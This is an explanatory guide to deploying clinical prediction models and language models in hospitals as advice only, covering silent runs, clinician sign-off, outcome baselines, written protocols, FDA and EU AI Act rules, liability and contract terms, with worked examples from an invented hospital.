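# Introducing AI Predictions in Hospitals as Advice Only: Human Sign-Off and Measuring Outcomes Against Earlier Care

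## What advice-only use is and why hospitals start with it

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate which patients are about to get worse. A model uses data already in the electronic health record (the hospital's digital file on each patient), for example pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and age. From these it computes the probability that the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will decline suddenly on the ward. In advice-only use, a clinician sees the model's output and must make a decision before anyone orders, gives or withholds anything because of it. Language models, which produce text instead of a score, can be used in the same way. A doctor enters a diagnosis and a treatment plan, the model returns comments, and the doctor keeps the plan or changes it.

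Two days after bowel surgery, a 71-year-old woman is on the ward when a nurse records a faster pulse and faster breathing at two in the morning. The software raises its estimate of her risk of sudden decline from 6% to 23%. The hospital has set the threshold for flagging a patient at 15%, so a notice appears on the ward doctor's screen. The doctor reads the record and examines her. If she looks ill, the doctor accepts the advice and orders blood tests and antibiotics. If her pulse and breathing are faster only because she has just walked back from the bathroom in pain, the doctor records an override, a decision not to follow the advice. Either entry is a sign-off, in which a named clinician accepts, changes or rejects the advice and takes responsibility for the decision. The outcome is whether she goes home or to intensive care some days later.

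### Four levels of use

A hospital can give the same software more or less influence over care. In a silent run, the model works on live patient data, but nobody treating patients sees its output. The hospital stores the scores and later compares them with what happened. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) calls this a silent trial and describes one for a model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants. The model performed worse in the silent trial than in development because the infants' ages, the proportion of left to right kidneys and the data format all differed. The trial let the developers discover this while no infant's treatment depended on the model.

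Advice with sign-off is the next level, as in the case of the woman on the surgical ward. A clinician receives the flag and takes every step after that.

At the third level, the software automatically pages a rapid response team (nurses and doctors who go to patients in sudden trouble) when it flags a patient. The team examines the patient before anyone treats her. People still choose the treatment, but this is no longer advice-only use, because the software has already sent the team to one bedside and away from others. The common phrase "human in the loop" fits both advice-only use and automatic paging, so anyone judging a hospital's evaluation has to check which one the hospital used.

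At the last level, the software acts without a clinician. It orders the blood test, starts the treatment or takes the patient off a monitoring list.

### An invented hospital

Evaluations of these models use four terms, which are easiest to learn from a single example. An invented hospital has 20,000 ward admissions a year, each counted as one patient, and 800 of these patients suddenly decline. The model flags 2,400 patients, including 480 of the 800 who decline.

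| | Declined | Did not decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 1,920 | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 320 | 17,280 | 17,600 |
| Total | 800 | 19,200 | 20,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients who decline whom the model flagged beforehand: 480 of 800, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to decline: 480 of 2,400, or 20%. Staff receive between six and seven flags a day, and four out of five are for patients who do not go on to decline. A flagged patient is still five times as likely to decline as the average patient, whose risk is 4%. The hospital can adjust the threshold. A lower one would catch some of the 320 missed patients, but staff would receive more flags.

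Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is, so a supplier's figure may not hold at another hospital. Suppose the same model is used at a hospital with 20,000 admissions and only 400 declines. It still flags 60% of the patients who decline (240) and 10% of everyone else (1,960). Positive predictive value falls from 20% to about 11%, even though the software hasn't changed. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem in a model that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms. Its developers can check it only on patients who also had a heart ultrasound. The disease has a different prevalence among all patients with an electrocardiogram, so the figure may not hold for them.

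Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If 500 patients each receive a predicted risk of 20%, about 100 of them should decline. If only 50 do, the model overstates the risk twofold, even though it may still rank patients in the right order. (The 20% in this example has nothing to do with the 20% positive predictive value, which averages over everybody above the threshold, including patients at very high risk.)

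The baseline is the care and outcomes of comparable patients before anyone saw the advice, measured with the same definitions used afterward. For the invented hospital, it starts with 800 declines in 20,000 admissions. The definitions matter because if the hospital counted every emergency call as a decline last year and counts only transfers to intensive care this year, it will record fewer declines even if no patient is better off.

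Real models can do worse than the invented one. Epic, a large supplier of medical record systems, sells a sepsis model that more than half of US hospitals have deployed. An outside evaluation, cited in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients. At a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, that would be 3,600 flagged patients, or almost ten a day.

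### Why accuracy does not establish benefit

None of these figures measures whether patients got better. A flag helps a patient only if it is correct, it tells the staff something they did not know, they act on it, and the treatment works.

Only a few correct flags may lead to a prevented decline. The invented hospital has 480 correct flags a year, and the shares used here are also made up but plausible. Suppose that in half of these cases the nurses were already worried and had called a doctor, which leaves 240. Suppose also that staff act on three quarters of those, or 180, and that acting early prevents the decline in one patient out of ten. The model then prevents 18 of 800 declines a year, a little over 2%. A yearly count of that size has a standard deviation of about 28 from chance alone, so the hospital could not detect the effect by comparing one year with the next.

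Developers mostly work on raising sensitivity. By the same rough arithmetic, raising it from 60% to 75%, with every other share unchanged, would prevent four or five more declines a year. Improving the response so that it worked in one patient out of five, rather than one out of ten, would instead prevent 18 more.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a health-care model should be actionable, meaning that it changes what clinicians do, and that this change should improve outcomes. Measuring the model's effect on outcomes requires comparing what happens to patients with the model to what would have happened without it. The usual performance measures don't make this comparison. The best known, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above a randomly chosen one who does not. Developers normally compute it from old records of patients whose clinicians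 never saw a score, so it doesn't measure how clinicians would respond to one.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) points out that a technically correct recommendation may still hurt patients if the threshold sends more of them onward than the service can handle. In the invented hospital, spending ten minutes on each flag takes 400 hours of clinicians' time a year away from other patients.

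Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%) at 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final documentation. In 118 encounters (8.0%), an existing risk disappeared entirely after the advice. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure. Nobody could have predicted this result from the recommendations alone, because they gave reason to expect both harm and benefit.

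### How often anyone has checked

Very few makers of medical AI have published a test of how their product affects patients' health. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public trial registry, and PubMed, an index of medical papers, for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Three devices had a trial whose primary endpoint was an outcome patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness, readmission, daily functioning or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure of health.

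This is partly because most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale but does not require a prospective trial.

The true count is probably higher than three. The search relied on public records, so it could have missed studies that manufacturers did not make public, and it did not look systematically for unregistered studies. It also did not compare these devices with devices that contain no AI, which may have gaps too. The count is also little direct evidence about ward risk scores, because 1,059 of the devices are for radiology, and a score that a hospital built for itself need not be on the FDA's list. The evidence for language models has a similar gap. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review of 4,609 clinical studies of such models, in which 1,048 used real patient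 data and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials.

ONC, the US federal office for health information technology (now also known as ASTP), reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The most common use was predicting the course of inpatients' illness. The survey for 2025 covers more kinds of AI, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used at least one of them.

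Most of the hospitals with predictive AI told ONC that they evaluate it, though often only in part.

| Type of check, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and 51% of hospitals responded. Between 15% and 21% said they did not know, depending on the question. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey question concerned checks on the hospital's own data, which is a stricter standard than trusting the supplier's figures. Still, a hospital could truthfully answer yes to all three questions without comparing any patient outcomes with a baseline.

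Independent hospitals use these models far less. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found adoption 26.8 percentage points higher among hospitals in a health system, after adjusting for characteristics such as size and ownership. ONC also found that hospitals in a system were more likely to check models locally for accuracy and bias, so a small independent hospital that buys a model may well have nobody assigned to test it.

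### The case for advice first, and two doubts

With so little known about benefit, a hospital needs a way to use a model that limits the damage from its errors, and clinician sign-off can help. In the invented hospital, we can assume that the treatment harms one in every hundred people who receive it needlessly. If the software treated all 2,400 flagged patients without sign-off, it would prevent 24 declines (one tenth of the 240 that staff had not already spotted) and harm about 19 of the 1,920 patients who were never going to decline. With sign-off, clinicians act on three quarters of the useful flags, as before, and prevent 18 declines. If they also recognize three quarters of the false flags as false, they harm about five patients. Counting a harm and a prevented decline as equal, which they may not be, sign-off raises the net benefit from five patients to 13.

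Advice-only use also has practical advantages. The hospital can switch the model off in an afternoon, because no part of care depends on it yet, and developers can learn where it fails from the written reasons staff give for overriding it. But sign-off cannot help the 320 patients whom the model missed, because there is no advice to sign. They may be worse off than before if staff begin to read the absence of a flag as reassurance.

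The calculation depends on clinicians telling good flags from bad ones, which they may not be able to do. If a doctor accepts every flag, the results are the same as those of an automatic system. In the Kenyan clinics, more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the documentation. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence, have also found that wrong advice makes clinicians' diagnoses worse. Clinicians may also dismiss good advice. At a positive predictive value of 20%, four in five flags are false alarms, and clinicians learn from them to dismiss the next flag. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. Citing recent work on oversight, they add that a clinician also needs the knowledge to judge the output, the attention to do so, the authority to refuse it and a real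 opportunity to intervene. They report little evidence so far that governance processes themselves reduce harm to patients. A hospital therefore has to test its own sign-off before counting it as a safeguard.

The other doubt is that caution delays benefit. The US health department is pressing for speed. In December 2025 it published ONC's *HHS Wants Your Ideas to Accelerate AI in Clinical Care* (2025). In the formal request, quoted in National Law Review's *HHS Asks the Public* (2026), the department seeks a "forward-leaning, industry-supportive, and secure approach". This shows political pressure, not that waiting has hurt anyone. The worry is still reasonable, and a hospital can roughly estimate the effect of waiting. If live advice would prevent 18 declines a year, a silent run of three months would forgo preventing four or five of them and spare about one patient a needless harm. A hospital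 with good trial evidence for the same model, in similar patients, should hesitate to stay silent for long. Most hospitals have no such evidence, so for them the 18 is a guess, and the real number could as easily be zero. The argument for relaxing sign-off later, once a hospital has its own results, is separate and stronger.

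## Choosing the decision, writing the protocol and settling responsibility

Before anyone connects a model to patient records, the hospital has to choose the clinical decision the model will advise on. Suppliers usually describe a product by what it predicts, such as sepsis or readmission, but the hospital also has to know who will receive the advice, what that person can do about it and how quickly, and what happens to similar patients today without it.

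One decision well suited to AI advice is whether a doctor should examine the 71-year-old woman on the surgical ward now or wait until the morning round. The ward doctor receives the flag and can examine her, order blood tests, start antibiotics or ask for more frequent observations, all within the hour. Without the flag, the doctor comes only if a nurse is worried enough to call. At night a nurse may have many other patients, so earlier advice could change what happens to her.

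Suppose a model predicts on admission, almost always correctly, which patients will stay longer than ten days, and shows the result to the ward doctor. The doctor can do nothing with the prediction, because patients already go home as soon as they are well enough, and most of the long stays come from frailty or from waiting for a place in a care home. If reading the prediction takes one minute for each of 20,000 admissions a year, doctors spend 333 hours a year on it and no patient is better off, so the hospital should reject the model despite its accuracy. The same prediction might be worth having if it went to a discharge planner, who could apply for the care-home place on the first day instead of the eighth.

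Language models need the same check. If the model comments on a treatment plan, the decision is whether to change the plan, and the doctor who wrote it has to see the comment before the order goes to the pharmacy.

The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) includes questions to put to a supplier at this stage. It recommends asking who is responsible for reviewing the output and acting on it, and lists a vague description of the user, such as "for clinicians in the ambulatory setting", as a warning sign. It also recommends asking whether outputs arrive in real time, late or in batches. Timing matters because a model that computes its scores once a day at noon can't give a doctor an up-to-date score at two in the morning.

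### What the protocol fixes

The protocol is the written plan for introducing and evaluating the model. The hospital signs and dates it before any clinician sees the advice. For the invented hospital, it might look like this.

| Item | Entry in the protocol |
|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Adults on medical and surgical wards, except those receiving only comfort care |
| Model version | Version 3.2, with no updates before the first full review except urgent safety fixes |
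| Threshold | 15% predicted risk, confirmed in the silent run |
| Primary outcome | Sudden declines per 1,000 admissions (cardiac arrest, unexpected death on the ward or unplanned transfer to intensive care) |
| Process measures | Time from flag to examination; share of flags with a sign-off within 30 minutes |
| Balancing measures | Antibiotic courses in patients without an infection; declines among patients with no flag |
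| Comparison design | The same wards in the 12 months before, alongside wards that do not yet have the advice |
| Review dates | One, three, six and 12 months after the start |
| Stopping rules | Pause if fewer than 10% of a month's flags are correct, or if the advice contributed to a death |
| Authority to switch off | The deputy medical director, or the duty manager at night |

The primary outcome is the hardest entry in the protocol to write. It should be something patients experience and staff can count the same way before and after the AI is introduced. Even a sensible definition can mislead if it counts transfers to intensive care as declines. Doctors who act on the AI's flags may transfer patients sooner, and the count then rises because care has improved. The hospital should therefore also report deaths, cardiac arrests and transfers separately.

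The protocol should also state how large an effect the comparison could detect. At the invented hospital, the number of declines would have to change by about 80 from one year to the next to stand out from chance, and the advice might prevent only 18. If the protocol leaves this out, someone may later take an unclear result as proof that the model failed, or credit the model with preventing 50 declines when the difference could easily be due to chance.

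A new model version can change which patients get flagged, so an evaluation that mixes two versions doesn't describe either one. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 56 articles and regulatory documents about AI medical devices and lists rules for updates and a record of versions among the most common requirements. The review also points to SPIRIT-AI, a checklist for the protocols of clinical trials that involve AI. A hospital that isn't running a trial can still use parts of it.

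*Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a book chapter on AI in academic medical centers, recommends that hospitals decide when they deploy a tool what the criteria for taking it offline will be. By the time a problem is obvious, people have built their routines around the tool and some have staked their reputations on it. The person with authority to switch it off should not be the one who championed its purchase, and should be able to switch it off without the supplier's help.

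### Why the order matters

Suppose the advice has no effect, and the hospital looks at ten outcomes after a year. If each outcome has a one in 20 chance of seeming to improve through luck, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one seems to improve is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat. But the people doing the analysis can also choose the wards, the months and the definition of decline, and each choice gives them another way to find an improvement that is only due to luck.

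A project team can honestly change its main outcome after seeing the results. If emergency calls fall by 12% and transfers to intensive care don't change, the team may conclude that calls were the sensible measure all along. A dated protocol that names transfers as the main outcome prevents this. The team can still report the fall in calls, but as something it noticed afterward and ought to test again. It can also amend the protocol for a good reason, provided that it records the date, the reason and whether anyone had already seen the results.

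### Whether the model is a medical device in the United States

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued on January 6. It is not binding, but it is the best guide to what FDA will do. To be exempt, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

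- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

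A button for accepting or rejecting the advice is far from enough for independent review. FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and show when a patient's data are missing. FDA gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision is not urgent. FDA still counts it as a device because the clinician cannot find out what information from the record the tool considered, how independent the validation data were or which variables influenced the recommendation.

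Urgency also rules out the exemption, because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time for independent review. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall in March, explains that the 24-hour version fails the condition on independent review.

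FDA also lists software as a device if it detects sepsis from a patient's record and alerts a clinician, or if it looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. The invented hospital's model is therefore almost certainly a device. Using it only for advice, with a clinician signing off every flag, does not by itself exempt it.

In 2022 FDA wrote that software giving a risk score for a specific disease would fail the condition on recommendations. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the agency has deleted this sentence but has not said that such scores can pass. If a supplier claims that risk scores are now exempt, the hospital should ask which of FDA's examples the supplier is relying on and whether the prediction is urgent.

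In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Cooley, a law firm with clients in the industry, criticizes the rule on urgency. It argues that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA bases its concern about automation bias on a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but experiments with clinicians also support the concern. The guidance gives less support for FDA's further claim that the bias grows when time is short.

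FDA has authorized at least one sepsis alert, a warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, as HealthDay (2026) reported in May 2026. In its own news release, the university credits the system with reducing deaths by nearly 20%. Suchi Saria, who led the work, said that no other cleared product looks for sepsis before a clinician suspects it. She has an interest in the claim, but if she is right, hospitals that use other alerts of this kind are using software that FDA considers a device and has not cleared for the purpose. A hospital should ask its supplier for the clearance and compare the authorized use with the patients in its own protocol. A hospital that builds its own model should also consider whether it needs clearance, because in its examples FDA classifies software by what it does, regardless of who wrote it.

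It is less certain whether language models are exempt from FDA oversight. There is a reasonable argument for exempting a model that comments on a non-urgent plan and links each comment to a published guideline. The argument is weak for a model that cannot identify its sources, because FDA still oversees software that bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information nobody can trace to accepted sources. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

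### The EU AI Act and American accreditation

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the maker and the hospital. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 covers the organization that uses the system. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, list the hospital's duties, which include following the instructions for use, checking that the input data are representative, monitoring the system and keeping its logs. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to reject the system's flag does not have that authority. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to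 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Dennstädt and colleagues write that these duties become enforceable in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on July 27 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists individually, such as triage of emergency patients. The later one applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, so it probably applies to a ward risk score. The EU's medical device rules apply in the meantime. Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready in an EU study cited by Dennstädt and colleagues.

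No US statute has an equivalent of Article 26. The closest is voluntary guidance issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, be open with patients, protect data, check for bias, monitor tools locally, report safety events confidentially and train staff. A hospital with a good protocol will already have done much of this.

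The Coalition also has a standard model card, a short summary of a tool's intended patients, performance and limits. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends demanding one before the evaluation begins, because a supplier that cannot fill in the results for different groups of patients probably doesn't know them. American hospitals also need those results because a federal rule, cited in the chapter, requires health systems to identify and reduce discrimination in their use of decision support. The rule falls under Section 1557, the antidiscrimination provision of the Affordable Care Act.

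### Ethics review and what patients are told

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. If the invented hospital compares its own declines before and after the advice to decide whether to keep the model, it is normally doing quality improvement. If it assigns wards at random to learn whether such advice works in hospitals generally, it is doing research and needs review by an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US. Many projects have both aims. Whether the hospital plans to publish does not by itself determine whether a project is research or quality improvement.

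If the software is a device that FDA has not cleared for this use, a study of its safety or effectiveness may come under FDA's rules for device investigations, whatever the hospital calls the project. Univo IRB's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) argues that ethics boards should no longer accept a sponsor's unsupported claim that its software is not a device. Univo sells ethics reviews and gains from stricter ones, but its advice fits FDA's guidance, under which software's status as a device depends on details such as its inputs and the urgency of the decision.

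A wrong flag poses the same risk to the patient whether or not the project is classed as research. The project team should not decide that classification alone. It can send the protocol to the ethics board and ask for a written decision before the silent run, which already uses patients' records. Boards generally do not approve research after the fact, so a team that asks late may be unable to use its data as research.

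Telling patients about the model is different from asking for their consent. Ethics boards can waive consent for minimal-risk research if the study would otherwise be impracticable, and hospitals rarely seek consent for quality improvement. Even when consent is not sought, a notice at admission can inform patients. It might read: "A computer program checks records on this ward for signs that a patient may be getting worse. It can be wrong. A doctor or nurse always decides what to do." The notice should also name someone to ask, and it should not offer an opt-out unless the hospital can exclude a patient from the model.

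In some places the law requires more. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. California requires a disclaimer on AI-generated clinical messages to patients unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. Dennstädt and colleagues explain that the AI Act will require hospitals to tell patients when they are interacting with an AI system and, on request, to explain the system's role in a decision.

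### What sign-off does to liability

Sign-off records who made a decision but does not transfer everyone else's responsibility to that person. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so most of what follows applies older law, which varies by jurisdiction.

Suppose the ward doctor overrides the 23% flag and the woman goes into septic shock four hours later. In a malpractice claim, the court would ask whether a reasonable doctor with the same information, including the flag, could have made the same decision. If the doctor examined her and wrote "pulse settled after rest, no fever, recheck in one hour", the note is evidence of careful judgment. If the log shows that the doctor dismissed the flag from another floor without opening her record, it is evidence against the doctor. Accepting the advice does not automatically protect the doctor either, because a doctor who gives a drug to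 a patient with a recorded allergy cannot blame the software for suggesting it.

A doctor might also be at fault for not using a model at all, though it is harder to say when. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated tool is so established, accessible and integrated into care that a court could reasonably expect professionals to consider it. Few tools can be near that point, because trials that measure patient outcomes are so rare. Installing a tool may still raise expectations of a hospital's own staff, because they can see a flag that doctors without the tool cannot.

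The hospital is responsible for which model it bought, whether it tested the model, how it trained staff and how much time it gave them. It is also usually liable for its employees' negligence. If a hospital expects one doctor to sign off 40 flags in a night while covering three wards, a signature on each flag may be stronger evidence that the hospital planned badly than that the doctor was careless.

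The supplier may be liable for a defective product or for misleading claims about performance. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Suppliers can try to shift the cost to the hospital by contract, for example with a clause that makes the hospital pay for any claim because a clinician reviewed the output. A hospital should refuse that clause, or at least limit it to the hospital's own errors.

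### Contract terms on logs, updates and publication

The hospital can carry out its protocol only if the contract gives it the data. The log should contain every prediction, with the time, patient, inputs, model version and threshold, and the clinician's decision. Scores for patients without a flag are essential. If the supplier provides only the 2,400 flags, the invented hospital cannot link the 320 missed patients to their scores, check the calibration below 15% or work out the effect of a lower threshold. The contract should let the hospital export the log in a usable format and keep it after the contract ends. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a year-long comparison.

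The AMA also advises settling whether the supplier or the hospital is responsible for monitoring, and how the hospital will hear about, review and approve updates. For an evaluation, the hospital needs the right to postpone an update until the next review date.

The contract should allow the hospital to publish its findings, including results that are bad for the supplier. For example, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring*, the vendor of the Epic sepsis model reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers at Michigan Medicine measured 0.63 in their own patients, but hundreds of health systems had already installed the model by the time they published. A supplier can reasonably ask for 30 days to read a manuscript, correct factual errors and remove trade secrets. It should not have a veto, and the hospital should get these terms in writing before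 it signs, while it can still buy from someone else.

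## Measuring the baseline and running the model unseen

Once the protocol and the contract are in place, the hospital can switch the model on without showing anyone its flags. This silent run tests the model on the hospital's own patients. It also records which patients the model flags, and their care and outcomes can serve as the baseline for the later evaluation.

### Setting up the silent run

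The hospital first connects the model to the live data it will use later. Old records are a poor substitute because a database may store a blood test result under the time the sample was taken, even if the laboratory took 90 minutes to report it. In a test on old records, a model running at 2:00 a.m. may then use a result that the ward did not receive until 3:30.

Next, the hospital locks the model version and stores every score with its time and inputs. For each input, it needs to record both when staff took the measurement and when the measurement reached the model. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that does much of this record-keeping at three institutions, for a model that predicts a gene mutation from images of tissue. The software gives each combination of slide and model version its own key, so repeated searches for new cases don't process the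 same slide twice. If the model crashes on a slide, the software can record a failed result so the hospital can count failures.

Ward staff can still learn the scores after the notice is removed from the screen. A ward list sorted by risk shows which patients scored highest, and a project nurse who also works shifts on the ward may be able to open the log. In *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), a separate research team recorded the predictions while the clinical team treated infants as usual. Whoever decides whether a patient declined should not see the scores either, since a high score could influence the decision in a doubtful case.

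After the last score, the hospital waits until the remaining patients have gone home or died. It can then check the stored data.

| Check | What the hospital calculates | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Share of scores that lack a recent value for an input | Two wards have new monitors, and their blood pressures never reach the model |
| Delay | Time from measurement to score | The score rises 50 minutes after the pulse did |
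| Calibration | Observed declines among patients with similar predicted risks | Of 500 patients with a predicted risk of about 20%, 50 decline |
| Subgroups | Sensitivity and positive predictive value by age, sex, language and ward | Sensitivity is 62% overall but 35% in patients who need an interpreter |
| Number of flags | Flags per day, per ward and per shift | One ward receives half of all flags, mostly at night |

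If a check fails, the fault may lie in the connection rather than the model. In *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, a protocol for a children's intensive care unit, Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022) test for this by replaying old patient data through the live system and comparing the results with those of the original program. They also log every system failure, because the model can't flag patients while it is down.

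### Models that did worse on live data

Kwong and colleagues tested the kidney model described earlier, which used ultrasound images to predict which infants had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys in the silent run. The model classified every kidney as obstructed, so its specificity (the share of unobstructed kidneys that it classified correctly) was zero. Its sensitivity was 100%, so a hospital that looked only at sensitivity would have missed the failure.

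The infants' ages and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but giving the model this information barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The developers had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new images were PNGs. When Kwong and colleagues saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

They then retrained the model on the new data and tested it on a second group of infants, where the AUROC was 0.91. The second group was necessary because a model retrained on one set of patients will usually look good on those same patients. A hospital that changes the model during a silent run should likewise restart its measurements with new patients.

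Most failures are less dramatic. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) ran a model unseen for six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London to predict whether children with heart disease would have a short or a long stay. Its accuracy was 88% in testing and 78% in 1,052 live admissions, so the share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to 22%. Rigny and colleagues still call the live results consistent with the earlier tests. Stating the lowest acceptable accuracy in the protocol beforehand would prevent disputes about whether live results are consistent with testing.

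A hospital can also run a model silently when its output is text. In a one-month trial, *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, the software recommended treatment for patients with blood cancers the day before specialists met to discuss them. The specialists, who hadn't seen the recommendations, reached the same decision in 53 of 64 cases (83%). With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 90%. Agreement also doesn't establish that the advice was right, since the software and the specialists could both be wrong. Reviewers would learn most from judging the 11 disagreements, ideally without knowing which recommendation came from the software. Another 28 cases didn't meet the trial's criteria, and a hospital would need to know whether doctors will use the software for such patients anyway.

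### How long to run it

The length of a silent run should depend on how many patients have the event, because the model's sensitivity is measured only on those patients. If the sensitivity is *p* and *n* patients decline, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The invented hospital has 800 declines a year, and its model has a sensitivity of 60%.

| Length of silent run | Declines | Margin of error for sensitivity |
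|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 92 | ±10 percentage points |
| Three months | 200 | ±7 |
| Six months | 400 | ±5 |
| One year | 800 | ±3 |

Three months is a reasonable choice because it is long enough to refute a supplier's claim of 75% sensitivity, and a full year would narrow the margin by only four more points. If the advice works as well as assumed earlier, withholding it for that year would also allow 18 declines it would have prevented. A hospital with half as many declines needs twice as long for the same precision. Tonekaboni and colleagues planned six months for a unit with 42 beds and about 200 admissions a month, partly to allow time for rare events.

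Checking subgroups takes far longer. If one in ten of the patients who decline needs an interpreter, a three-month run includes 20 of them, and the margin of error is 21 points. After a year, the margin is still 11 points. The hospital could detect a model that fails badly in this group, but it could miss a moderate difference. It can pool results with other hospitals that use the same version, or continue the subgroup check after the advice goes live. If a test with 20 patients finds no significant difference, the hospital should not report on that basis that the model is fair.

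A three-month run also covers only one season. If it takes place in summer, the hospital should check the number of flags again when influenza arrives.

### Building a baseline from the stored scores

After the advice goes live, comparing flagged patients with all of last year's patients would be misleading, because the model flags patients for being at high risk. At the invented hospital, 20% of flagged patients decline, compared with 4% of all patients the year before, so this comparison would make the advice look very harmful.

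The stored scores solve this problem because patients can enter both groups by the same rule, when their score first crosses 15%. The baseline group comes from the silent run, when nobody receives a flag, and the comparison group comes from the later period, when the ward doctor does. The hospital can then measure the same things in both groups from the time of crossing, such as how long it took a doctor to examine the patient, the antibiotics given and the outcome. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, used scores that nobody had acted on as a baseline in this way.

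Comparing only flagged patients also makes an effect somewhat easier to detect. Among all patients, the yearly number of declines would have to change by about 80 to stand out from chance. Among flagged patients, who have 480 declines a year, a change of about 60 is enough. But the advice might prevent only 18, so one hospital is still too small to detect the effect, even though a matching entry rule makes the comparison fairer.

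The protocol calls for a 12-month baseline, but the silent run lasts only three months. The hospital can calculate scores for the nine earlier months by running the locked version on old records, as long as the model receives only the information that was in the record at each moment. It can check this reconstruction against the three silent months. If the live system flagged 600 patients in those months and the reconstruction flags 700, the reconstruction is probably using information that reached the record too late for the live system to use.

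Patients without a flag belong in the baseline too. In the invented hospital, 320 of the 17,600 unflagged patients (1.8%) deteriorate. If that share rises after the advice goes live, staff may have started to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance.

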